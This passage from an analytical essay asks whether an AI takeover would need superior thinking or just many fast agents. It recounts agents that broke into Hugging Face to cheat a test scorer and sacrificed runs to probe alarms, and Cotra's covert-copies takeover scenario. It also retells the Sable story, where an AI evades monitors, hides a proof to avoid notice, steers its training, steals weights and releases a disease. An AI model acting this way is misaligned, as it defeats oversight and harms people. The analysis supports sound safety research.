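Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One asked the board for permission to email a researcher and politely request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed, but the break-in continued.

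At about half past one on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The agents had learned little from the attack that could help them fool the scorer.

### What one agent could not have done

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. For example, the agents rebuilt many of the impossible test programs to make them solvable and shared tools for getting onto the internet. A single agent with enough time might have done some of this.

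The experiments that ended an agent's run are stronger evidence. An agent cannot read the result of an experiment that shuts it down, so another agent has to. A group that can keep working after losing members can therefore learn what happens when one of them sets off an alarm. Grace suggested that a comparable speed superintelligence can do whatever a collective can, but these experiments are an exception because extra speed does not help an agent that has stopped running.

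The investigators' conclusion is a judgement, because nobody ran one agent alone for comparison. They could not test the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They acknowledge that the agents never achieved their main aim in the period studied, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped.

The investigators also depended on AI to read the evidence, about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and wrote more than a thousand pages. These copies made mistakes, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made the group look better organised than it was. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The basic counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the stories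 about particular agents.

### Fewer, slower or weaker agents

A handful of agents would probably never have formed a group. OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched, but if it was 30,000, the 1,200 that found the board were one in 25. If ten agents each had that chance, two or more would find it only about 6% of the time. A group that small would also soon run out of volunteers for experiments that end an agent's run.

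But individual agents made the main discoveries. One suggested the method for producing flags, and agent 38148c found both the login details and the first way into Hugging Face. A few skilled agents might therefore have broken in if they had happened to look in the right places. Having many agents made it more likely that one would look there, and then allowed hundreds of them to exploit the discovery within a day.

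Speed mattered most once the attack had begun. GPT-5.6 Sol normally runs at about five times the human pace assumed for the data centre, and the research model's speed is not public. The agents had roughly two days between the first successful break-in and the lockout. If Hugging Face had reacted just as quickly to a slower attack, agents a fifth as fast would have got only as far by the lockout as the real agents did in about ten hours, when they could read files but not yet run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. Speed mattered less for the projects on the message board, because OpenAI left them undisturbed for days.

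A few faster agents could not easily have replaced the 1,200. Ten agents would have had to run 120 times faster to do as much work, and the fastest service OpenAI has announced for GPT-5.6 Sol runs at 14 times the standard speed.

The attack does not seem to have required superhuman quality of thinking. An AI-assisted essay in Venkatesh Rao's newsletter Contraptions points out that it used ordinary kinds of security weaknesses, which a good human team could presumably have exploited too. But much weaker agents would have struggled. On 19 July, according to Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report, agents based on a stronger model found the old messages and completed a project the first group had left unfinished. They had the first group's notes and, by then, more control over OpenAI's computers, so their success was not due to better thinking alone.

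OpenAI had trained the research model to keep trying when a task looked impossible. This persistence falls outside the three forms of superintelligence, but an equally capable model that gave up sooner might never have looked for other agents. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22% of the test.

### Swarms that people design

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran a more controlled experiment in the same month. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how hundreds of agents tried to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original code. Planner agents divided up the work, and worker agents, often running on cheaper models, carried it out. Cursor compared an old version of the swarm with a new one, giving both the same models and a four-hour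 limit.

The old swarm, with Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker, became so disorganized that Cursor paused it within two hours.

| Measure, with Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code in two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | Over 70,000 before the pause | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts over the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
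| Separate components | 54 | 9 |

Much of the old swarm's activity came from agents getting in each other's way. Planners unaware of each other duplicated work, and the program ended up with three separate SQL packages. In the new swarm, planners had to make sure that no two groups were deciding the same question, and a neutral agent settled conflicting edits. Cursor also had agents review the work using different information or different models. No one type of reviewer caught every mistake, but reviewers with different weaknesses caught more together.

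After four hours, the new swarms passed between 73% and 85% of a test suite that the agents did not know about, compared with 11% to 77% for the old ones. Every new swarm eventually passed the whole suite. The number of agents and the amount of activity are therefore poor measures of what a collective can do. The agents on OpenAI's message board had similar problems and invented their own rules to deal with them within days, without help from engineers.

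The experiment also shows that little of the work needed the best models. With GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, the job cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work, it cost $1,339, including only $411 for the workers. Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large task, such as dividing it up and choosing the design, need a leading model. A few excellent planners with many mediocre workers might therefore be nearly as dangerous as a group made up entirely of excellent models, and much cheaper to run.

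That may be less true of a takeover than of a database. SQLite has a manual that describes the finished product in detail, and workers can test their code in seconds. A takeover has no such manual, so many more of its steps might need good judgement. Lin also suspects that the swarm does well mainly because each agent can concentrate on a small piece of the job, rather than because many agents work at once. The article gives no graded result for a single agent, so it's unclear how much of the success came from the number of agents.

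### More than half way to takeover?

In the week the investigators published their report, Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent taking a shortcut for a few minutes or hours, such as editing the tests its program had to pass. The agents in the Hugging Face attack pursued projects for days, collected resources that might be useful later, and gave up their own chances for the group.

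In Cotra's takeover scenario, AI agents secretly set up a group of copies on an AI company's own computers. Cotra thinks this will probably be possible within six months unless security improves dramatically. The hidden group recruits each new model and may influence how the company trains the next one. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, and governments and armies come to depend on the same systems. The group would not need to be large or brilliant at first, because the company would keep supplying it with better models.

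"Half way" is an impression, and it describes the agents' motives and cooperation better than their power. Compared with Karnofsky's AIs, these agents had shared aims and the beginnings of an organisation, but no income, no site of their own and no weapons. One unexplained shutdown removed most of them. They could not start new copies of themselves during the period the investigators studied, so OpenAI determined how many there were.

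The agents also had a narrow goal, which was to pass a test that people had given them. Contraptions accepts that they made their own plans and, to some extent, organised themselves, but finds no sign that they invented an independent final goal. Cotra would reply that an agent determined to pass a test has reason to seize the computers that run it, and might go on to seek control of more. The incident supports the first claim much better than the second.

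Another objection is that OpenAI made the attack easy. The same essay cites the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that one can judge an attacker's ability only against the defences it faced. OpenAI ran unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards on poorly isolated computers, and did not watch them closely. Better isolation might have prevented the attack. That is only partly reassuring, because a takeover would also begin wherever the defences were weakest.

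The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticises an essay by Patel for calling the groups of agents "civilizations" and saying that agents "sacrificed" themselves. The agents used the word "sacrifice" in their own messages, but that doesn't show that they felt anything. The removal test doesn't depend on whether they did, because an experiment that ends one agent's run gives the others information either way.

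Cotra considers the agents' indifference to people the most comforting part of the story. They hardly thought about whether a person might be watching, and the stronger agents of 19 July were so conspicuous inside OpenAI's systems that the company soon shut them down. Cotra doubts that this indifference will last. The agents planned around an automated scorer because the paper they had read described one. If it had described human inspectors, they might have put the same effort into deceiving people.

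## Takeover by an invention that people do not foresee: nanotechnology and the Sable story

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used kinds of security weakness that human experts already knew about. In other scenarios, an AI wins by thinking of something that no person has thought of, such as a new technology or a new way of influencing people. Writers seldom explain how this would work, and Chin (2025) complains in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that accounts of AI catastrophe rarely go step by step from today's systems to a threat to humanity. Yudkowsky has provided two accounts that are detailed enough to analyze, an example in a 2022 essay and a long story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares.

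### Machines too small to see

The essay *AGI ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In its main example, an AI follows much the same plan as the people in "That Alien Message". It orders molecules from laboratories and gets somebody to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory, and the machines it builds copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, because a better mind might have a better plan.

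In the story, a whole civilisation spends more than a century on the plan, but the AI in the essay has to find the answer by thinking better.

Almost all the difficulty lies in making the first factory, because the number of factories then grows quickly. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), whose deliberately cautious calculations have such factories doubling in number every hour. At that rate, a factory weighing a trillionth of a gram would become a million tonnes of factories in eighty hours.

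### Can thinking alone design it?

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that this is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing need not take long. They point out that living cells already contain machines that build other machines, so such machines must be possible. They also argue that people can discover by calculation that a technology is possible long before anyone can make it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman worked out that all the world's books would fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide, and computer memory has been shrinking towards that limit ever since. People have therefore foreseen nanotechnology for decades without knowing how to build it.

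*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that no mind could work out how to build nanobots without new experiments. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because others have already thoroughly tested every chip on it. Molecular machines have no comparable set of tested parts, and exact simulations of large molecular systems are infeasible. The essay concludes that people could delay the invention by years if they refused to let the AI use a first-rate laboratory.

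The history of the field supports this. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, written by a computational physicist, reviews a collaboration that set out in the early 2000s to build tiny factories from diamond-like materials and hoped to sell them by 2030. Its theorists designed a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but even the better version failed four times out of five in one of their simulations. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, abandoned diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurred images. The physicist guesses that such factories are at least sixty years away at the current pace, if they are possible at all. In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that they would arrive by 2010. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, is also highly uncertain whether anyone could make self-copying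 machines of this kind.

Yudkowsky replied to the nanobots essay that people had argued to him in the same style in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, which is nothing like a superintelligence, later did so. This is a fair warning against declaring problems unsolvable. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of measured protein structures, and nobody has comparable data for nanomachines that have not been built.

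Another participant in that discussion gave a better reason to think quality could replace some experiments. People need constant tests because they make so many mistakes, so a mind that made far fewer could do much more work between tests. If a design has a thousand parts and each is 99% likely to be right, the whole design has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of working the first time. If each part is 99.99% likely to be right, the chance is about 90%. However, the AI must get this accuracy from somewhere, and if it needs a measurement that nobody has made, it cannot get it through careful thought.

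A reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* asked whether a million cooperating superintelligences could succeed within a few years, and put the chance of some very powerful kind of tiny factory at about 50%. The reader expected such a population to produce brilliant ideas easily, and thought that either experiments or computing would limit progress first. The physicist expected the limit to be experiments, since hired people work at human pace and an automated laboratory would take years to build. Neither thought that a lack of insight would be the main limit, so even here a better mind would spend much of its time waiting for experiments or computing.

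### The story of Sable

The book's story avoids this problem for most of its length. Sable is an AI that a fictional company, Galvanic, has just finished training. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the book appeared.

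Within an hour, Sable has changed how it thinks so much that Galvanic's monitors can no longer recognise a plan to escape. It solves a few modest problems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis unproved, because a proof would attract attention. It repeats certain thoughts while it works so that the next round of training will strengthen them in later copies.

Galvanic then sells access to Sable. Copies at various companies begin to coordinate. They steal the model and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips. Sable wants to make itself more intelligent, but it doesn't understand its own mind well enough to do so without changing its goals. It therefore breaks into Galvanic and replaces a smaller model, Sable-mini, with its own version, which the company releases to the public. Over the next five months, Sable earns and steals money, recruits people, promotes robotics and begins to sabotage rival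 AI projects.

Next, Sable has a specialised copy of itself design a contagious disease, and arranges for the disease to be released. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. The survivors devote every available chip to Sable-mini, which designs their treatments, and they stop resisting automation because so many workers are dead. Sable does not understand itself well enough to become a superintelligence until three years after it leaves the laboratory. It then develops nanotechnology in about a week.

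Molecular manufacturing thus arrives when people have already lost. Yudkowsky and Soares planned the story this way so that the takeover would not depend on it. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another supplement on the website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the first night to the superintelligence.

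### Which steps need a better mind

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable, on its first night, thinks at a hundred vectors per second on each of its 200,000 chips, where a vector is a list of numbers. If a vector equals one word and a person thinks 200 words a minute, each chip thinks at thirty times human pace, and the chips together do as much thinking as six million people. The book compares Sable to 200,000 brains that share their memories, so Bostrom might count it as a single large mind.

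The table marks what each step needs. "Insight" means an idea that human experts don't have, and "skill" means what a good expert can already do.

| Step | The molecular machines | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the plan | Skill, once somebody has imagined the machines | Skill |
| Staying unnoticed | Skill, because few people are involved | Perhaps insight on the first night, then skill |
| Getting resources | Skill | Skill and numbers |
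| Inventing | Insight | Insight for the disease and for redesigning itself |
| Building | Insight, to manage without a laboratory of its own | Numbers, human helpers and factories |
| Acting | Little, once the machines exist | Numbers and speed |

If the AI in Yudkowsky's essay is only as capable as a good human expert, it fails at the invention, on which the rest of the plan depends. Speed and numbers might make up for this if the AI had years of undisturbed research. A sufficiently brilliant mind could succeed without speed or numbers, since the plan requires only one good design and one careless person.

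Sable's takeover depends much less on brilliance. Skilled criminals already steal data and money. Sable also tries to influence its own training, and the book notes that Anthropic's Claude tried a less sophisticated version of this in 2024. An expert-level Sable would have trouble with the disease and would need a different way to make people depend on it. It would also have trouble becoming a superintelligence at the end, but by then it would control most of the economy and have plenty of time.

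The story also requires many copies of Sable, however. A few copies could not befriend thousands of people, work in every large company or treat patients around the world. In the book, a chip at first needs an hour to work out each patient's cure, so ten million chips would need about a month to work out cures for eight billion people. Speed matters most on the first night. At human pace, any one chain of thought would have only sixteen hours to develop a new way of thinking, compared with the equivalent of twenty days at thirty times that pace.

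AI in Context changed the story in a similar way for a forty-minute video. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary tokens, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own weights directly. The makers say this shows that a risky scenario doesn't require a major breakthrough in how AIs are built. A story can't prove that, since its writers decide what succeeds, but the plot has no obvious gap without the single merged mind.

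### Why a crowd may not be enough

Some problems may nevertheless be too hard for any number of lesser minds. A group can use an idea only if at least one member can form it and enough of the others can recognise it. If no member can form it, adding more members with the same limitation won't help.

In *Building the Everything Machine*, Anissimov argues that a country is not a smarter-than-human intelligence, just as a tribe of chimpanzees is not a smarter-than-chimpanzee one. No number of chimpanzees would discover algebra. But chimpanzees also lack language, to which Skalse attributes most of humanity's success. The comparison shows that adding more minds cannot make up for every difference in ability, but not that a similar difference could exist between humans and a more intelligent mind.

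A chess game in 1999 was a more direct test. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, played against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far better than its average member because a few strong players did most of the analysis and the others learned whose advice to follow. The crowd could recognise good ideas that most of its members could never have formed, but it could not play better than its best analysts for long enough to draw the game.

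More searching alone would have helped the crowd very little. Genewein and colleagues note that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a million times as many searchers trying every move would see less than two moves further ahead for each side. Strong players and good programs succeed by leaving unpromising moves out of their search.

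Scientific communities are better at forming ideas than at recognising them. Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results. This suggests that having more people helps to produce discoveries, given enough time, since several people eventually found what one had found before. But the evidence is biased, because history records only the ideas that somebody had and so omits any discovery beyond every human mind.

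### Many attempts and a reliable check

The best argument that numbers could be enough is that a group doesn't need insight if it can make many attempts and reliably tell which one worked. *AGI Ruin* gives an example, although Yudkowsky uses it to make a different point. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. It learned without human games, using only an enormous number of attempts and a rule for determining who had won. This made it a much better player, so many attempts and a reliable check can also produce quality.

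Evolution has used the same method for much longer, and it produced every animal and plant without any insight. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show a limit of the method, which is that it rarely finds a design that is useless until several parts are in place at once. If an advantage requires five genes together, and one in ten individuals carries each of them, only one in 100,000 has all five, and its offspring will usually lose the combination. An engineer who understands the design can put in all five parts at the same time.

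Many attempts can therefore replace insight only if partial success is visible, or if the answer is close enough to what the group already thinks that somebody will find it. There must also be a reliable way to check each attempt. Mathematics often has one, but a secret plan that can be tried only once does not. Yudkowsky similarly argues that nobody could make a thousand failed attempts at a drastic act on people's behalf, such as destroying every AI chip in the world, because people would notice.

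An imperfect reviewer is a poor substitute for a real test. Let p be the share of proposed plans that would work, a the chance that the reviewer approves a working plan, and f the chance that it approves a bad one. The probability that an approved plan works is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

If one plan in a thousand would work, and the reviewer approves all of those but also 1% of the others, only 9% of approved plans would work. That percentage is the same for a billion proposals as for ten thousand. A second reviewer who was just as good and made independent mistakes would raise it to 91%. Another copy of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes and raise it much less.

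An AI could reduce the problem by dividing its plan into parts and testing the ones it can. For example, it could try a break-in on a copy of the target's software, or run a fake company for a year to see if anyone asks questions. Large numbers of ordinary minds could do this well. Judgement matters most for the parts that the AI can't test, such as how a government will react to something that has never happened before.

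### Superhuman persuasion and strategy

An AI that cannot invent a new technology might still persuade people to hand over what it needs. *AGI Ruin* counts this level of ability as dangerous because a mind that can treat humans as "manipulable machinery" needs only some two-way channel to them. Yudkowsky suspects that producing text that people read would be enough for an AI much more intelligent than its readers.

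He once tried a version of this himself, playing an AI that wanted to get out of a sealed computer in five text conversations. Three of the people guarding it let it out, although they had expected to refuse. He has not published the conversations, so nobody else can tell what worked, but it seems that a persuader with only human ability can get at least some people to give in.

Experiments with real models show a moderate advantage over people in persuasion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. The human debaters it was compared with were ordinary participants rather than politicians or con artists.

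*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger series of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions were less accurate.

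A shift of 26 points after one conversation is large by the standards of political campaigns. Getting an engineer to hand over a password would be much harder, because a participant risks nothing by stating a new opinion. The models knew many facts and could produce them quickly, which is closer to an advantage in speed, but they had no superhuman insight into people.

An AI that needs help and doesn't care who provides it can make up for a lack of persuasive talent by approaching many people. Suppose one person in ten thousand would help and one in a thousand would report the approach. A million conversations would then produce a hundred helpers and a thousand reports. The AI can continue if the police file each report as ordinary fraud, but the whole campaign is in danger if somebody compares them. Sable has this option because Sable-mini is in contact with the public.

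The AI has no such choice if it must win over one particular minister or guard. It gets few attempts, and a failed one may warn the target. It could rehearse with copies of itself playing that person, but their reactions would reflect only what the AI already believed about the person. A much better understanding of people would help a lot here, but there is no evidence yet of how much better that understanding could be.

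Strategy has the same problem with feedback. Sable's most important strategic idea is to cause a crisis in which people choose to give it control, so that it need not fight them. The idea is clever, but two human writers thought of it. Any plan in a story by human writers is one that humans can think of, so such a story cannot contain an example of the strategic insight that people are supposed to lack.

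### What no mind can do

Even a perfect thinker would face limits on what it could predict. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, concentrate on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. According to the calculation reported in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Measuring the position a million times more precisely would therefore extend the forecast by fewer than nine collisions.

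Heninger and Johnson think that parts of the human brain may be chaotic in the same way. If so, even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone would respond, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. They acknowledge that the evidence about whole brains is unsettled.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that this kind of argument could also be used to show that humans can't make plans, which they clearly can. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* added that a skilled player only needs to keep the ball on routes that score, not forecast its whole path. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that people deal with weather largely by preparing for whatever comes.

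These replies are right about plans that can be adjusted along the way, but chaos is a greater obstacle to plans that need a long series of exact predictions. The release of Sable's disease involves a distracted security monitor and neighbours who play the bagpipes on a dare. Sable would have needed extraordinary luck if its plan had depended on those events happening that night. With enough other people under its influence, it could have prepared many opportunities and used whichever one worked, which is again an advantage of numbers.

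Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Apart from the pace of physical processes, they list as limits the finite speed of light, the energy that computing requires, incomplete and imprecise observations, and problems no computer can solve. An AI cannot deduce a fact that has left no trace in its data, such as a password somebody chose at random and never wrote down. For some problems, it may find no method much better than trial and error. Participants in the nanobots discussion give the example of Bitcoin mining, where more computing helps but more intelligence hardly does.

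But Genewein and colleagues caution that such limits seldom settle practical questions. Nobody can tell from the speed of light or the theory of computation whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a brain. Limits on what is computable often concern the worst case, and a good approximation may be enough. A takeover could likewise succeed with a crude machine or an unreliable ally.

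### Moves that nobody can list

Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections to particular steps by arguing that people cannot list in advance what a better mind would find, just as a scientist in 1850 could not have listed most inventions of the following century. In the coda to the Sable story, they compare humanity to someone playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The person can't predict its moves but can confidently predict the result. They present only the ending of their story as a forecast.

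This is a good reason not to feel safe just because the nanotechnology example has problems. But the comparison with chess assumes much of what is in dispute. In chess both sides start with equal forces, the rules never change and the program can see the whole board, whereas an escaped AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity and only partial information. Even a strong chess program can lose to a much weaker player if it starts without its queen.

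The answer is also difficult to test. If showing that a method would fail only means that the AI would have chosen another, then no detail about nanotechnology or persuasion could count against the conclusion. One would have to ask instead how large an advantage in thinking must be to overcome a given disadvantage in resources, and how quickly an AI could obtain more resources.

Defenders can guard the steps that lead to an invention without predicting the invention itself. Someone could have noticed eight terabytes of stolen weights, or 2,000 chips running a model that the company had not put there, even though nobody at Galvanic could have foreseen nanotechnology arriving in a week.

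## The mathematical proofs of 2026: better thought or more of it

Mathematical research doesn't depend on slow physical processes such as growing cells or shipping cargo, and a computer can check a finished proof. AI systems settled several famous problems in the second half of 2026, so these results should give some idea of whether the systems think better than people or just think more. Most of the proofs exist in Lean, a programming language in which the author writes out every step of an argument and a small program called the kernel checks each one.

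### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that such a breakdown can happen in finite time. An unreleased OpenAI model found the proof. Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification.

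That is 880,000 agent-hours, or a hundred years of continuous work for one agent. If the agents wrote at the Standard speed of GPT-6 Astra, they produced about 150 billion tokens, which would cost $7.5 million at Astra's list price. The real figures could be quite different, because the agents ran on a model that was not for sale.

On the same assumption, 10,000 agents thinking at human pace would have needed 17 days instead of 88 hours, and the proof would have been just as good. Speed is necessary in mathematics only if a rival is close. The number of agents mattered more, because a single agent would have needed at least a century to do the same amount of work. But a few agents may have found everything that mattered while the rest followed dead ends.

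Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were working on a rival proof with the help of language models. On 20 November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Two people with AI tools could therefore go further than the 10,000 agents had, although by then they'd had ten weeks to study OpenAI's proof.

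### Local smoothing

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, which also settled two other central conjectures of analysis. The key was a new auxiliary equation, according to 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and the Lean version the next day, so the system can turn an argument into checked code quickly. The dates don't show how long it searched for the argument or how many agents took part.

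Even the search time would be of little use without the number of agents. A proof found in three days could have taken one agent 72 hours of work, or ten thousand agents a total of 720,000 hours.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. It states that the function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is one half, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions. This means the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

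On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and also covered a more general version of the hypothesis. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

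Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of Alpöge's announcement. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published an argument that Alpöge built on, to 16 November. Alpöge chose the general direction, to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Grey Enlightenment (2026), in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power they used, so the 41 days, unlike the 88 hours, can't be converted into an amount of work.

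An earlier result about the zeta function is better documented. In August, an Anthropic employee ran a session in which one copy of Claude gave instructions to others. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) contains the transcript of one of these sub-agents, E2, whose task was to develop a particular idea for limiting where the function can be zero. E2 found that the idea did not work. It then turned the same mathematical object around and reached a result by a route its instructions had not suggested. E2 worked without internet access and took three and a half hours and 54 messages. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians examined the work, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

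That looks like insight from a single agent. However, Anthropic published this transcript because E2 succeeded. If a hundred other sub-agents had failed that night, the result would also owe a good deal to how many sub-agents tried.

### What mathematicians make of the proofs

In an interview that Williams quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Alpöge's description of the proof fits the second possibility. It derives from an argument by Stepanov that settled a similar question in a different number system. Stepanov's method relies on an expression that equals zero several times over at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, operations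 that carry a function from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have about √X links, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million.

Alpöge says there were dozens of such surprises. He is well placed to judge, but he is also an Anthropic employee describing his own proof. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. The Lean and Mathlib communities do refer to its "new ideas", which they hope mathematicians will now explain.

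The proof's length suggests a less flattering explanation, that Claude succeeded by carrying out a search too long for people. At ten lines a minute, a full-time reader would need fourteen years to read its 17 million lines. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke, that the true figure was 60,000, and that most of it was probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

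He was right about that. Within five days, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in just over three weeks. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the short version passed every check. The original proof's length was therefore due more to how Claude and Alpöge worked than to how much the theorem requires.

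However, people still don't fully understand the argument. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out one essential bound. AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, earlier in the autumn. Human experts understood that proof sooner, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). But a theorem can have large implications even if its proof uses only familiar methods.

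The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that results like these are not proofs in the full sense, because a proof should be something people can share and learn from. The mathematician Kit Yates takes nearly the opposite view in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and expects people to remember the Riemann proof as the moment AI overtook humans in perhaps their most difficult mental endeavour. De Toffoli and Duede may be right about what mathematics is for, but an AI would only need to know that a theorem was true to use it. Their objection matters here because people can't tell how original an argument is until they understand it.

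A proof written without AI may eventually provide better evidence. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI, though he says it is far from ready. If it can be made to work, one person could have proved the Riemann hypothesis given enough years, and Claude's advantage would look more like speed. Its failure would show very little, since many excellent mathematicians had already failed.

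One of the results OpenAI announced in October was its system's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logical problems are for computers. This result is harder to explain as a faster version of what people were already doing, because most specialists had believed the conjecture and hundreds of papers assumed it. But researchers put little effort into disproving a statement they think is true, so the AI may have succeeded partly because few people had tried.

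### The same kind of model on a small budget

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits them to an internal model, apparently the one that had solved Navier–Stokes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372. The model solved 63% of these completely and special cases of another 27%.

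The results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, per result, which rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents. On the estimate above, the Navier–Stokes search used between 7,500 and 150,000 times as many tokens as one of these results. Yet Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the cheap results important enough for a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

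This is the best evidence that quality contributed a great deal. A human specialist usually can't settle a major open problem for $1,000, no matter how many problems they can choose from. But the model also had 4,000 chances, and 91% of the problems yielded no published result. That rate can be excellent for someone who needs many results, but an AI that needed the answer to one particular problem would probably not have gotten it.

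### How to tell better thinking from more of it

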